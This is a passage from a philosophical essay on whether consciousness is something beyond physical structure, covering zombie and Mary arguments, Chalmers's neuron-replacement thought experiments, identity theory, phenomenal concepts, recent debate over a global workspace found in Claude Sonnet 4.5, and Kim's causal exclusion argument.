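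Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers raise a more technical objection, which Roelofs tries to answer in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*. Chalmers counts truths about space as structural, but elsewhere he defines spatial words by space's role in causing our experiences of space. If "distance" partly means something that causes experiences of distance, we can deduce a truth about experience from a truth about distance, and his premise is trivially false. Roelofs argues that a small change to the premise avoids this result and isn't ad hoc. The objection looks more like a problem with the wording than with the main idea, because putting experience into the definition of a spatial word doesn't explain experience.

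Type-A materialists again reject premise 3, since they think that truths about consciousness are truths about what a system does. A subtler objection is that experiences have a structure of their own. Orange looks more like red than like green, and a chord sounds like several notes at once. Perhaps a neuroscientist could find the same pattern of similarities in the brain and deduce the experience from it. Chalmers answers that the similarities in experience hold between particular qualities, and that you could know the whole pattern without knowing the qualities. For example, a colour-blind person could learn from a chart that orange lies between red and yellow without learning how any of the three looks.

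### Mary

Frank Jackson gave another argument while he was still a dualist. Mary is a neuroscientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision, including the complete connection structure of the human visual system, but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she does, there was a fact she didn't know in the room even though she knew all the physical facts, so not all facts are physical.

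The story has a partial real-life counterpart in Knut Nordby, a Norwegian scientist who studied the biology of the senses and had no cones, the cells in the retina that make colour vision possible. The idea is older than Jackson's version. C. D. Broad argued in 1925 that an archangel with unlimited mathematical powers could know the exact structure of ammonia and still be unable to predict how it smells.

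The replies resemble those to the zombie argument. Type-A materialists say that Mary learns no new fact and gains at most an ability, such as the ability to recognise or imagine red. They have to deny that she was wondering about anything when she wondered what red looked like. Type-B materialists say that she learns an old fact in a new way, as you might know that Mark Twain wrote a book and later learn that Samuel Clemens wrote it. This description is more natural, but it depends on the same unexplained identity between experience and brain process. Her case therefore adds little for someone who has already made up their mind about zombies, but it does show that the epistemic gap doesn't depend on imagining strange creatures, since it involves only an ordinary person seeing red for the first time.

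### Laws connecting brains and experience

If the dualist arguments succeed, dualists still have to explain why experience follows the state of the brain so closely. Chalmers proposes **psychophysical laws**, basic laws of nature that connect physical states with experiences. Physicists already treat some properties, such as mass and charge, as fundamental, meaning that they don't explain them in terms of anything else. Chalmers would add experience, or some simpler property that gives rise to it, to the list.

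Interactionists think these laws run in both directions, and epiphenomenalists think they run only from brain to experience. Either way, the laws would be contingent, as most people think the law of gravity is. A zombie world is one without them, but in our world they would hold without exception.

A property dualist doesn't have to believe that experiences come and go independently of the body. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) separates the question of how strong the link between brain and experience is from that of which physical properties it involves. The dispute over physicalism is about the strength of the link, so we could settle it and still not know whether experience depends on, say, the chemistry of neurons or how they are connected.

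Chalmers himself thinks that whether a system is conscious depends on how its parts are connected. His principle of **organisational invariance** says that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experience. A functional organisation is in effect a connection structure. It consists of the system's parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which the parts respond to one another and to inputs. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and for brains Chalmers usually works at the level of neurons. The two systems must also be in matching states at the time, because systems with the same organisation can have different experiences if one is awake and the other is asleep.

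Many people find it incredible that reproducing a brain's organisation could be enough to produce a mind. Block pointed out that the population of China could, with suitable instructions, reproduce that organisation, and he thought it bizarre that a group mind should result. John Searle made a similar point about water pipes. Chalmers replies that it seems just as bizarre that a hundred billion neurons should produce a mind, yet they do. Since intuitions about unusual systems don't settle much, he tries to argue from a brain to a silicon copy in small steps.

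### Fading qualia

Suppose that silicon can't support consciousness. Then there could be a robot with chips in place of your neurons, connected in the same way, that behaved just as you do but felt nothing. Now imagine that you are at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, watching players in bright red and yellow while the crowd roars. A surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip that takes in the same electrical and chemical signals and sends out the same signals. She then replaces the neighbouring neurons one by one until none are left. The organisation is unchanged at every stage, so you go on cheering and complaining about your head. At the last stage, you have the same make-up as the robot.

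If Robot feels nothing, then your experience must have disappeared at some point. Perhaps it vanished all at once, when the surgeon replaced one particular neuron. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because the surgeon could then turn your experience on and off by swapping that one cell back and forth, and the laws of nature would contain a sudden jump unlike any we know of.

The alternative is that your experience faded. (Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience "qualia", hence the name of the argument.) Chalmers calls someone halfway through the process Joe. Perhaps Joe sees a tepid pink where you saw bright red, hears a distant rumble and has only a slight twinge in his head. But since he has the same organisation as you, he says that the uniforms are dazzling, the noise is deafening and the headache is awful. If believing something is a matter of how the brain functions,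 he believes it too, so he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences even though he is rational and attentive.

When you fall asleep, your experience fades, but your abilities fade too, and you don't insist that you are wide awake. Chalmers knows of no case in which a conscious person whose mind was working properly was as badly wrong about their own experience as Joe would be. He concludes that your experience probably wouldn't fade, and therefore that Robot is conscious.

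Searle imagined the replacement of neurons with chips differently. In his version, you notice yourself going blind and want to cry out, but hear your own voice calmly reporting a red object. You wouldn't be wrong about your experience, because you would know what was happening. Chalmers replies that no part of the system could hold this knowledge. Your remaining neurons are doing just what they did when they supported the thought that this was a good game, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are horrified. So you can't be thinking anything new unless your thoughts no longer depend on your brain.

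### Dancing qualia

The replacement argument doesn't show whether Robot's experiences are like yours. Robot might see blue where you see red, and the people in between could then see shades of purple without being wrong about how vivid their experiences were. Chalmers has a second argument for this case.

If the replacement happens in ten stages, each covering a tenth of the brain, then two neighbouring stages must have noticeably different experiences, because red and blue are too different to be linked by ten steps too small to notice. For simplicity, we can suppose that you are at one of these two stages and see red, while someone called Bill is at the next and sees blue. The only relevant difference between you and Bill is that one circuit is made of neurons in your head and of silicon in his.

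Now a surgeon installs a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in your head as a backup, with a switch that puts either circuit in control. While your own circuit is running, you look at an apple and see red. When she flips the switch, you have the same working parts as Bill, so the apple should look blue. She flips it back and forth, and the apple changes between red and blue. But your organisation is the same as if she had left the switch alone, so you don't mention the change, pause or look twice. Chalmers thinks it absurd that someone could look straight at such a large change and not notice it. He adds that if this were possible, it might be happening to us all the time, because the molecules in our neurons are always changing in ways that make no difference to what the neurons do.

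Chalmers acknowledges that the argument doesn't rule out differences in experience too slight to notice, such as seeing one shade of dark red instead of a nearly identical one. It also doesn't rule out that experience depends on how fast a system runs or on its history, though he sees little reason to believe either.

He also says that if surgeons performed the experiment on him, he would report no change, and that this evidence would be hard to dispute. But the report couldn't support his argument, because his organisation would stay the same and lead him to give that report whether or not his experience was changing. The argument therefore has to rest on the claim that attentive people notice large changes in their experience.

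That claim has exceptions. *Consciousness is not what it seems* (Frankish 2025) describes experiments on change blindness, in which viewers often miss large changes in a picture, such as a car switching colour, if the screen flickers or their eyes move during the change. These results make it easier to believe that people can be badly wrong about what they see. But in the experiments the flicker or eye movement hides the change, and nothing similar would hide the apple's change of colour. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) reports that Chalmers originally thought the dancing argument was stronger but now prefers the fading one.

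Even if both arguments succeed, they don't show that consciousness is nothing more than organisation. They start from the fact that you are conscious, which you know from experience and can't deduce from your wiring. Chalmers also grants that fading and dancing qualia are coherent ideas, however unlikely. He concludes that, under the natural laws of our world, systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experience. He calls this view nonreductive functionalism, and it is compatible with both property dualism and physicalism. So if we learned that a silicon copy of a brain was conscious, that would count against the view that neurons are essential, but a dualist like Chalmers would have expected it.

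### Objections to the replacement arguments

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt that anyone could make the chips. They have argued that perhaps only neurons and similar cells could do everything that neurons do. This doesn't refute Chalmers's principle, which would still apply to any system with the same organisation as a brain. But if they are right, the principle doesn't apply to silicon, because no silicon system would ever have that organisation.

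A more direct objection is that people are sometimes badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who have gone blind insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as yours. Block thinks this begs the question. If Joe says his headache is terrible when he can hardly feel it, then his ability to report on his experience isn't working, and Chalmers can call him healthy only by assuming that health is a matter of functional organisation. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers needs a firmer basis for his claim about introspection, but wouldn't be surprised if someone found one. It is hard to see where it would come from, though, because all our evidence that rational people judge their experiences accurately comes from people with ordinary brains, and whether the same holds for people who are half silicon is close to the point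 in dispute.

Sebastián and Martínez have tried to make sudden disappearance less bizarre. Mogensen describes their proposal, in which the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to the equation dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵. L falls as the number of active neurons falls. As L decreases, the stable level of vividness also declines, but only to about 0.7. When L drops below −¼, the only stable level is zero, and experience disappears. A tiny loss of neurons can therefore end experience without any jump in the underlying law. Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that experience obeys such an equation. Besides, H would still pass through every value between 0.7 and zero, so experience would be faint for a period, perhaps a short one.

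Mogensen suggests that in the middle of the process there is no definite fact about whether Joe is conscious. If a bronze statue of Aristotle were replaced with gold, a speck at a time, without changing its shape, at some point it would be unclear whether it still counted as a bronze of Aristotle, but it would never become a bronze of anybody else. Similarly, if your vivid experience of the game is a certain pattern of activity in brain tissue, then as chips replace neurons, it becomes unclear whether the pattern still counts as brain activity, and so whether Joe still has your experience. But it never becomes a different pattern, so he never has a faint experience in place of your vivid one. If this is right, there is no stage at which someone is both definitely conscious and wrong about what he feels.

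This requires borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. Mogensen answers that life evolved gradually, so a sharp line between the last unconscious creature and the first conscious one would be very hard to believe.

The suggestion is harder to defend if the surgeon replaces all the neurons involved in vision first. You would expect Joe to lose his sight and keep his hearing while still claiming to see, which is the sort of error Chalmers finds implausible. Mogensen avoids this by assuming that activity in one part of the brain produces experience only as part of an overall pattern, so no single sense can be lost on its own. In the working-paper version of the article, Mogensen (2024) called the need for this assumption the reply's greatest weakness. Still, the reply shows that someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue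 doesn't have to accept either fading or sudden disappearance.

Supporters of integrated information theory reject the idea that function is enough for a different reason. They identify an experience with a system's cause-effect structure, so they accept that two systems could perform all the same functions while only one was conscious. In *The Problem with Phi*, Cerullo uses the replacement arguments to challenge this view. The original version would pose little problem for them, because Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, and Christof Koch accept that an electronic device with connections and dynamics like those of a brain would be conscious. In Cerullo's version, tiny robots replace the neurons but only send out signals. A conventional computer running a feedforward program calculates what each robot should do and instructs it by radio. According to the theory, the resulting system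 has no consciousness at all, although it behaves as you do. Cerullo concludes that, if the theory is right, your experience would fade or disappear as your neurons were replaced.

Cerullo says that you would be aware of the fading but unable to report it, as in Searle's version. Chalmers replied to Searle that a system can't gain new thoughts if its organisation hasn't changed. In Cerullo's example the organisation has changed, because signals that used to travel in loops between neurons now pass through a program without loops. A defender of integrated information theory can therefore accept Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips but deny that it applies to the computer.

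## When separating consciousness from structure is a dualist mistake

In the 1950s, U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart suggested that treating consciousness as something additional to the brain's activity is like knowing all about an electric discharge and still looking for the lightning. Lightning is the discharge, but nobody could have pointed out that mistake before physicists studied electricity. On Place and Smart's view, correcting the dualist would likewise require scientists to find out what pain is, whereas a guide could correct Ryle's visitor to Oxford by explaining the word "university".

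### An identity that scientists discover

Place, in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?*, distinguished two uses of "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition. "His table is an old packing case" also means that the thing is this and nothing else, but you have to look at the table to find out whether it's true. Place thought that philosophers who rejected the brain-process view on purely logical grounds had confused the two uses. They pointed out that you can say without contradiction that somebody is in pain while nothing is happening in his brain. Place agreed, but replied that you can also say without contradiction that somebody owns a table and no packing case, and a table can still be an old packing case.

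Place still had to explain why it is usually so convincing to reason from separate meanings to separate things. If every table were a packing case, he suggested, we would come to treat being a packing case as part of what "table" means. So when the meanings of two words stay unconnected, we are usually right to think that the words refer to different things. The exceptions are cases where we can't observe something in both ways at once. From a distance, a cloud is a large, fleecy mass that keeps changing shape. From inside, it is a mist of droplets with no visible shape. The two descriptions stay independent in our language, yet nobody thinks that a cloud is something in addition to its droplets. Place thought that consciousness and brain processes were likewise the same thing under two independent descriptions.

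Correlation alone doesn't establish an identity. The tides follow the phases of the moon, but a record of the tides isn't a record of the moon. According to Place, we accept that lightning is an electrical discharge because the discharge produces the light that leads people to report a flash, and so directly explains what they observe. To show that consciousness is a brain process, scientists would therefore have to explain people's reports of their experiences by what happens in their brains.

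Place thought that this looked harder than it was because of an error he called the phenomenological fallacy. When you see a green after-image, nothing in front of you or in your brain is green, and the error is to conclude that the green thing must be on some sort of inner cinema screen. Place thought you were only reporting the sort of experience you normally have when you look at a patch of green light. A physiologist can therefore explain your experience without finding anything green. She has to find a process of the kind that normally occurs when people look at green things, and show how it leads you to describe your experience as you do.

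This removes one bad reason for being a dualist, but it doesn't help us choose between Place's view and epiphenomenalism. An epiphenomenalist thinks the brain process causes both the report and the experience, so he could accept any physiological explanation of the report.

In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart argued for identifying sensations with brain processes because doing so is simpler. Only separate things can be correlated. A detective can correlate footprints with a burglar, but she can't correlate Bill Sikes the burglar with himself. So if sensations are only correlated with brain processes, they are something extra, and basic laws must connect the two. Smart found such laws hard to believe in. He expected future physicists to discover new basic laws, but he thought those would relate simple things, such as particles. A law for sensations would have to relate them to arrangements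 of perhaps billions of neurons. He called sensations conceived in this way "nomological danglers", a term he took from Herbert Feigl, because they would hang from the rest of nature by these peculiar laws.

Smart admitted that this was largely "a confession of faith". Chalmers, who believes in such laws, could reply that they may turn out to concern some simpler property that gives rise to experience. But nobody has found such a property, so Smart's complaint still has some force.

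The objection that worried Smart most was about properties. Suppose that having a yellow after-image is a brain process. We can pick out this process by how it feels or by what a neurologist measures, so it seems to have a felt property as well as physical ones. If so, Smart's theory avoids non-physical events but still includes non-physical properties, which is property dualism.

Smart answered that people don't mention a felt property when they report an after-image. Someone who reports a yellowish-orange after-image means roughly that something is going on in her that is like what goes on when she really sees an orange in good light. She leaves open what it is, just as you can truthfully say that someone is in the room without knowing that it's the doctor. Smart called such language "topic-neutral" because physicalists and dualists can both use it.

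His answer works only if we can notice that two things are alike without being able to say how, and he wasn't sure we could. It seems we can, since people often see a family resemblance between two faces without being able to name the feature that makes them alike. But the topic-neutral description leaves out what the dualist cares about. Before Mary left her black-and-white room, she could have known that something goes on in other people that is like what goes on in them when they see an orange, but she still seems not to have known what the color orange looks like.

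### Kripke's objection

Place and Smart both thought that consciousness is a brain process but might not have been. Saul Kripke argued against this idea of contingent identity in lectures he gave in 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. Smart had compared sensations and brain processes to the Morning Star and the Evening Star, which people took for two stars until astronomers discovered that both were Venus. But there is no possible situation in which Venus is not itself. Some other planet could have appeared in the evening sky, and people might have called it "the Evening Star", but it wouldn't have been Venus.

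An identity can be necessary even though somebody had to discover it. If pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres (C-fibres, in philosophers' usual example), then no creature could have had one without the other.

It seems that a creature could have the same connection structure as us without being conscious. Kripke thought that physicalists had to explain this impression away, and he showed how to do so for heat, which physicists identify with the motion of molecules. We seem able to imagine heat without molecular motion, but he said we are actually imagining something else that gives people the sensation of heat. Heat and the sensation of heat are distinct, so either could occur without the other.

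This explanation doesn't work for pain, because you are in pain exactly when you feel pain. When we imagine C-fibres firing without any painful feeling, we are imagining that the pain itself is absent, not just a symptom of it. Chalmers's reply to the comparison with water, described earlier, develops this argument.

Kripke regarded the mind-body problem as wide open and didn't claim to have proved dualism. But he did show that Place and Smart couldn't hold both that a pain is strictly identical with a brain process and that this identity is contingent. If the two are identical, the pain couldn't have been anything else. Many later physicalists accept this, and say that the identity is necessary although nobody could work it out by reasoning alone. They then need a new explanation of why it seems contingent.

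### Two ways of thinking of one property

The most popular explanation is about the concepts we use when we think about our own experiences. Brian Loar published an influential version in 1990. When you have a headache, you can think of it as this feeling, and recognise it if it comes back, without describing it as whatever makes you reach for the aspirin. A neurologist might think of the same state using a theory about neurons. You can't tell from either way of thinking that the other is about the same state, so you can't get from one to the other by reasoning alone.

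Philosophers call the first kind of concept a **phenomenal concept**. Kripke had assumed that if two concepts of one thing seem to be about two things, at least one of them must pick the thing out by an appearance it might have lacked. Loar thought instead that both concepts could pick out the property directly, and that they seem to be about different properties because they play such different roles in our thinking.

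David Papineau adds an explanation of why the identity still feels wrong even to people who accept it. When you think about pain using a phenomenal concept, you usually have a pain or imagine one, so the thought itself includes something like the feeling. A thought about C-fibres doesn't include the feeling, but it can still be about pain. People can easily mistake this difference between the thoughts for a difference in what they are about, and conclude that the C-fibres leave out the pain.

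This also adds detail to the physicalist account of Mary. She can't form the phenomenal concept of red until she has seen something red, so when she leaves the room she gains a new way of thinking about a property she already knew under a scientific description.

Chalmers has an argument against all explanations of this type. Let C be the claim about our psychology that is supposed to explain why experience seems to be more than a physical process. For Loar and Papineau, C is the claim that we have phenomenal concepts. Chalmers asks whether we can conceive of a physical duplicate of our world in which C is false.

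1. If we can, then we can't deduce C from the physical facts, and physicalists have explained one gap by introducing another.
2. If we can't, then C is also true of zombies. But zombies aren't in our situation, because you know that you have a headache while your zombie twin's claim to have one is false. So C can't explain the situation we are in.

Some physicalists, including Katalin Balog, think that the first alternative doesn't harm physicalism. If a phenomenal concept is partly made of an experience, then anyone who imagines away all experience has also imagined away the concepts. The new gap is the same as the old one, and it appears wherever we use a phenomenal concept to describe something, which is where defenders of phenomenal concepts would expect it. Balog and others set out to explain why our failure to deduce experience from physics doesn't reveal a second property, and they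 never promised to make that deduction.

This reply seems enough to keep physicalism consistent, but it gives nobody a reason to become a physicalist. A dualist can agree that we think about experience in two ways, and even accept Papineau's account of why C-fibres seem to leave something out, but still hold that in this case something really is left out. We would need another argument to decide between physicalism and dualism, such as Smart's appeal to simplicity.

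### A test for dualism

Philosophers and scientists often accuse one another of dualism without defining it. The definitions used here suggest that someone is a dualist if they think consciousness could differ between two cases that are physically identical, including in their structure.

Both halves of the condition matter. If you think only living neurons can feel anything, you think a brain and a silicon copy with the same connections could differ in consciousness. That view denies that consciousness is a connection structure, but it isn't dualist, because the brain and the copy are made of different things. Similarly, supporters of integrated information theory, which some critics call dualist, hold that two machines with the same behaviour can differ in consciousness, but only if their connections differ.

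"Could" has to cover worlds with different laws of nature. Chalmers thinks the silicon copy would have the same experiences as you, and that our world contains no zombies. He is a dualist because he thinks zombies could have existed under different laws. So a dualist may tie consciousness more closely to structure than many physicalists do.

In *Three axes of consciousness* (Experience Machines), Robert Long uses this point to explain why Chalmers co-wrote a paper with him and others on how to look for signs of consciousness in AI. Chalmers's involvement had puzzled people who thought a property dualist should have no interest in the inner workings of computers.

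Having two concepts doesn't make anyone a dualist by this test. Before astronomers discovered that the Morning Star and the Evening Star were both Venus, one of them could have explained how the two names differ in meaning without being committed to two planets. Block's distinction between experience and access is likewise a distinction between concepts. He also thinks that experience and access can in fact occur separately, but they would then be two brain processes, and both could be physical.

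### Experience that nobody can report

In 2011, Michael Cohen and Dennett argued against theories that separate consciousness from function. They imagined what they called a perfect experiment, in which surgeons isolate the areas of a patient's brain that process colour. These areas still receive signals from the eyes and work normally, but they can't send anything to the areas responsible for attention, memory, decisions and speech. You show the patient a red apple. He says that he can't see any colour, and nothing he does suggests otherwise.

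According to some theorists, activity within the visual areas is enough for experience, whether or not the rest of the brain can use the information. These theorists seem committed to saying that the patient is experiencing red. Cohen and Dennett ask what could justify that claim. The patient sincerely denies it, and no further scan could help, because researchers relied on people's reports to learn which brain activity goes with experience. Cohen and Dennett conclude that science could not study an experience cut off from every function.

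Block had already offered an answer to this kind of objection in 2007. He thinks we should accept whichever theory makes best sense of all the evidence, and that reports are only part of it. His main example comes from experiments by the psychologist George Sperling, who briefly showed people three rows of four letters. They said they had seen all or nearly all the letters, but could name only about four. When a tone played just after the letters disappeared to indicate which row to name, they could usually name about three of that row's four letters, whichever row it was. Block infers that they had experienced nearly all the letters, but that only a few could reach the system for reporting at any one time. He thinks that if we find such cases and learn what is happening in the brain's visual areas, we could reasonably conclude that the same activity produces experience even where no report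 is possible.

Critics answer that Sperling's subjects may have experienced a grid of letters without experiencing which letters they were, until the tone made them attend to one row. Even if Block is right about Sperling's subjects, the isolated colour area is a much harder case for him. The subjects could report any of the letters, though not all of them together, whereas the patient can't report anything about the colour processing, so Cohen and Dennett have a good point about evidence.

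But a theorist can think that the patient experiences red without being a dualist. She thinks so because of what is happening in his visual cortex, and her theory doesn't allow two physically identical brains to differ in experience. She may be wrong about where experience happens, and perhaps nobody could prove her wrong, but many claims about physical things are also impossible to check.

A similar charge came up in 2025, after Scott Alexander published *The New AI Consciousness Paper* on Astral Codex Ten, reviewing the paper that Long and Chalmers had worked on. Alexander complained that philosophers who set out to explain phenomenal consciousness often pull a "bait-and-switch" and explain access instead. He thought the paper partly did this too, by treating global workspace theory as a theory of experience, although the theory's supporters usually present it as a theory of access. He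 described a company in which ten employees email daily reports to a boss, who uses them to make decisions and emails instructions back. As far as he could tell, the company meets the theory's conditions. It is easy to accept that the boss has access to the information, but Alexander asked whether somebody dies when the company goes out of business.

The first commenter in a Hacker News discussion of *The New AI Consciousness Paper* objected that keeping the two kinds of consciousness apart "is essentially dualism". The commenter was right that a person can reasonably believe there is no experience apart from access, but someone who disagrees isn't necessarily a dualist. Alexander says it would matter to him if a robot brain that did all the same things replaced his own. That doesn't require dualism, because the robot brain would be physically different. He comes closest to dualism when he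 asks whether it isn't easy to imagine a zombie world in which feedback occurs without experience. But a physicalist who uses phenomenal concepts to explain the gap would agree that such a world is easy to imagine and deny that it is possible.

The dispute came up again in 2026, when researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported finding something like a global workspace in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for internal states that the model was poised to put into words, and found that it used the same states in reasoning. In one experiment, they replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it was reading a Spanish passage. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, but when they let it continue the passage, it carried on in Spanish.

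In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) welcomed the result. They helped develop the workspace theory, and they hold that for information to enter the workspace is simply for us to be conscious of it. They expected critics to object that none of this shows there is anything it is like to be Claude. They replied that talk of qualia often reveals a "crypto-dualism", in which only biological brains have some ingredient that no machine could acquire.

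Whether it is dualist to say that consciousness requires an extra ingredient depends on the ingredient. Dehaene and Naccache themselves list several physical differences between Claude and a person: Claude has no body, it forms no lasting memories of its conversations, and its signals pass forward through the layers without the loops that sustain activity in a brain. Someone who thinks that experience requires a body, lasting memories or such loops believes in a physical ingredient. The charge of dualism would apply to a critic who said that a machine could match a human being in every physical respect and still lack experience. Few people who doubt that Claude is conscious need to make that claim.

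In the same collection of commentaries, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Long are more cautious. They say researchers generally accept that access and experience are two concepts but disagree about whether they are two phenomena. To the extent that Claude has a workspace, they count this as evidence of access consciousness, but they remain very uncertain about whether it has experience. Their position does not require a non-physical property.

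Erik Hoel's doubts, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, are about measurement, and a committed physicalist could share them. The researchers found the supposed workspace by looking for what the model was disposed to say. Hoel argues that if consciousness is just information available for report, the theory's predictions and the reports used to check them come from the same source and can never conflict.

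### The charge against physicalists who find zombies conceivable

Type-B physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. In another Reducing Suffering essay, Tomasik accuses them of being property dualists in disguise.

Tomasik starts from Chalmers's contrast between experience and water, but uses a car instead of water. Somebody who knew how atoms behave could in principle work out that the right arrangement of them would take people places, but type-B physicalists can't do this for pain. They observe that pain accompanies a certain brain process and claim that the two are identical. Tomasik thinks they have only described a correlation between the brain process and a second property, which doesn't even explain why our brains believe in it.

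By the test above, type-B physicalists aren't dualists. They say that no world with our physics could lack our experiences, whatever else was different about it, and dualists say that one could. Tomasik objects that type-B physicalists haven't justified their claim that experiences are identical to physical states. This is a serious objection, and Place would have agreed that correlation isn't enough to establish identity. But people can hold a position without a good argument for it, so type-B physicalists would still be physicalists even if their view were unjustified.

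Tomasik might reply that the test is too generous. A few philosophers believe that the laws of nature could not have been different, and one of them might hold that pain is distinct from any brain process but that a necessary law ties the two together. She would also say that zombies are impossible, even though her view has two properties. It is hard to name any observation that would distinguish her view from an unexplained identity, which is why Chalmers thinks that type-B physicalists are technically materialists but give up much of the spirit of materialism. The two views differ in how many properties they posit, and anyone convinced by Smart's appeal to simplicity will think this is a good reason to prefer the identity.

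Tomasik also offers type-B physicalists a dilemma. The first possibility is that experience depends only on what a system computes, but he thinks there will often be no fact about which computation that is. For example, a circuit might combine the binary strings 001 and 100 to give 101. If we read the digits in the ordinary way, it has added 1 and 4 to get 5. If we use a common code for negative numbers, 100 stands for −4 and 101 for −3, so the circuit has in effect subtracted 4 from 1. If one experience went with addition and another with subtraction, the circuit would apparently have to have both.

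A physicalist who identifies experience with a connection structure doesn't have to choose between the two interpretations, because the voltages and the rules by which they affect one another are the same however we read the digits. She still has to say which parts and rules count, since we can describe a brain at many levels.

On the other side of the dilemma, experience depends partly on the material, such as the electrochemistry of neurons. Tomasik objects that experience would then have no effects, because anything with the same functional organisation would also say it was conscious, whatever it was made of. Block's example of a hydraulic computer shows that this doesn't follow. If pain is an electrochemical process, and that process makes you say "ouch", then pain makes you say it.

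Tomasik's account of experience is closer to his opponents' than his accusation suggests. He thinks that knowing what an experience is like means being the system that has it, and that no amount of outside information about the system can make you that system. He therefore says that both kinds of physicalist are right in a way. He still denies that zombies are conceivable, arguing that a system can't fail to be itself. A dualist would object that a rock can't fail to be itself either, and nobody concludes from this that it feels anything. Tomasik admits that he can't defeat the intuition that experience is more than being the system.

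In a note he added in 2017, he withdrew part of the charge. He had assumed that all type-B physicalists leave the identity unexplained, but had since learned that some use phenomenal concepts to explain the gap in a way he found sensible. He now criticizes only those who offer no explanation.

### Searle's reply

John Searle has been accused of dualism more often than most, because he rejects both dualism and the usual forms of materialism. He says that the brain causes consciousness and that consciousness is a higher-level feature of the brain, as solidity is of a table. The table's molecules cause it to be solid, and its solidity has no causal powers beyond those of the molecules in that arrangement. In this sense, he says, consciousness is causally reducible to the activity of neurons.

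Searle denies that consciousness is ontologically reducible, which would mean that it is nothing but the activity of neurons. Once scientists learned what causes solidity, they could redefine it in terms of molecules and set aside how solid things feel to the touch. A definition of pain that set aside the feeling would leave out what we wanted to talk about. According to Searle, consciousness has a "first-person ontology" because it exists only as somebody experiences it. He thinks property dualists see this difference and wrongly infer that consciousness must be something over and above the brain.

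Critics find it hard to see how Searle's view differs from property dualism, since he holds that consciousness is real, caused by the brain and irreducible to anything you could describe from outside. Tomasik adds that Searle admits that zombies are conceivable, and perhaps that they are possible. Yet a physical duplicate of you would presumably have whatever first-person existence your brain gives you.

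The test gives a clear answer only if we know what Searle means by "causes". Suppose the brain produces consciousness as molecules produce solidity. A table must be solid once its molecules hold together in the right way, so consciousness likewise could not differ while the physical facts stayed the same, and Searle is not a dualist. But if the brain produces consciousness only because the laws of nature happen to connect them, then the same brain could have produced no consciousness under different laws, and Searle holds the same dualist view as Chalmers.

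In his review of Chalmers's book, Searle seemed to accept that with different laws there could be a world with the same microstructure as ours and no consciousness. He thought this proved nothing, because with different laws we can also imagine pigs that fly, and flying is still a physical process. But a pig's particles would have to move differently for it to fly, while every particle in the zombie world does just what it does here. If Searle really accepts that such a world is possible, he is a property dualist, whatever he calls himself. If he doesn't, he needs to explain why the comparison with solidity holds. His remarks about definition don't explain this, since they concern which words we choose to redefine.

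### Whether dualism is a mistake

Some people knowingly hold dualist views, so showing that a view is dualist doesn't necessarily refute it. Showing that Searle is a property dualist is a problem for him, because he denies it, but Chalmers has said for decades that he is one. Dehaene and Naccache write "crypto-dualism" as though the word were already an objection, but someone who accepts dualism because of the zombie argument will want to know which premise is false.

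The commenter who replied to Alexander said that giving up dualism feels wrong, but that our intuitions about our own minds are often wrong, as when people believe they decided to do something that was really a reflex. This is a reason to be less confident in the intuition that experience is something extra, but it doesn't show that the intuition is false. Chalmers's argument about structure and dynamics also doesn't rest on introspection alone.

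Smart's argument from simplicity goes further, because it applies even if dualism is coherent. But we should prefer the simpler theory only if it explains as much, and dualists think physicalism leaves experience unexplained. The argument from causal closure is harder for dualists to answer, because it seems to imply that a non-physical pain would have no physical effects.

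## Whether a category of structure can cause behaviour

The argument from causal closure threatens non-reductive physicalism as well as dualism. Non-reductive physicalists think that mental properties depend completely on physical ones without being identical with them, and the philosopher Jaegwon Kim aimed the best-known version of the argument at them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, it is the leading objection to their view. If it works, it may also show that categories of structure have no effects. Many different circuits contain a closed loop, so having a closed loop isn't the same property as having any one of those wirings, and a circuit's exact wiring seems to produce all the effects.

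### Kim's exclusion argument

Suppose you touch a hot stove, and the pain seems to make you wince. But your face moved because motor neurons released neurotransmitters onto the muscles. Those neurons fired because others did, and so on back to the nerve endings in your finger. A physiologist could describe the whole chain without mentioning pain. Kim's **exclusion argument** starts from this observation.

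1. Mental properties are distinct from physical properties.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. Physical events do not routinely have two separate sufficient causes.
4. Therefore, mental properties do not cause physical events.

Premise 3 allows for rare cases of overdetermination, such as two simultaneous fatal gunshots. But it would be strange if every wince and every spoken word had two separate causes, each sufficient on its own.

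| Position | Response |
|---|---|
| Identity theory | Rejects premise 1, because the pain is the brain process |
| Interactionism | Rejects premise 2 |
| Overdetermination | Rejects premise 3 |
| Non-reductive physicalism | Restricts premise 3 to causes that could occur without each other |
| Epiphenomenalism | Accepts the conclusion |

Kim wanted to give up premise 1 wherever he could. He thought we could reduce beliefs and desires to whatever physical states play the right causal role, but by 2005 he had concluded that the felt quality of an experience can't be reduced in this way and so has no effects.

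Someone who thinks that "conscious" classifies connection structures might say that the argument doesn't concern her, because each conscious system's wiring has effects and she never claimed that the category was a further cause. But she presumably wants to say that people talk about their experiences because they have the kind of structure we call conscious. Barnden's brick was a birthday present, but that isn't why it broke the window. She needs a reason to think that being conscious, unlike being a present, can explain what something does.

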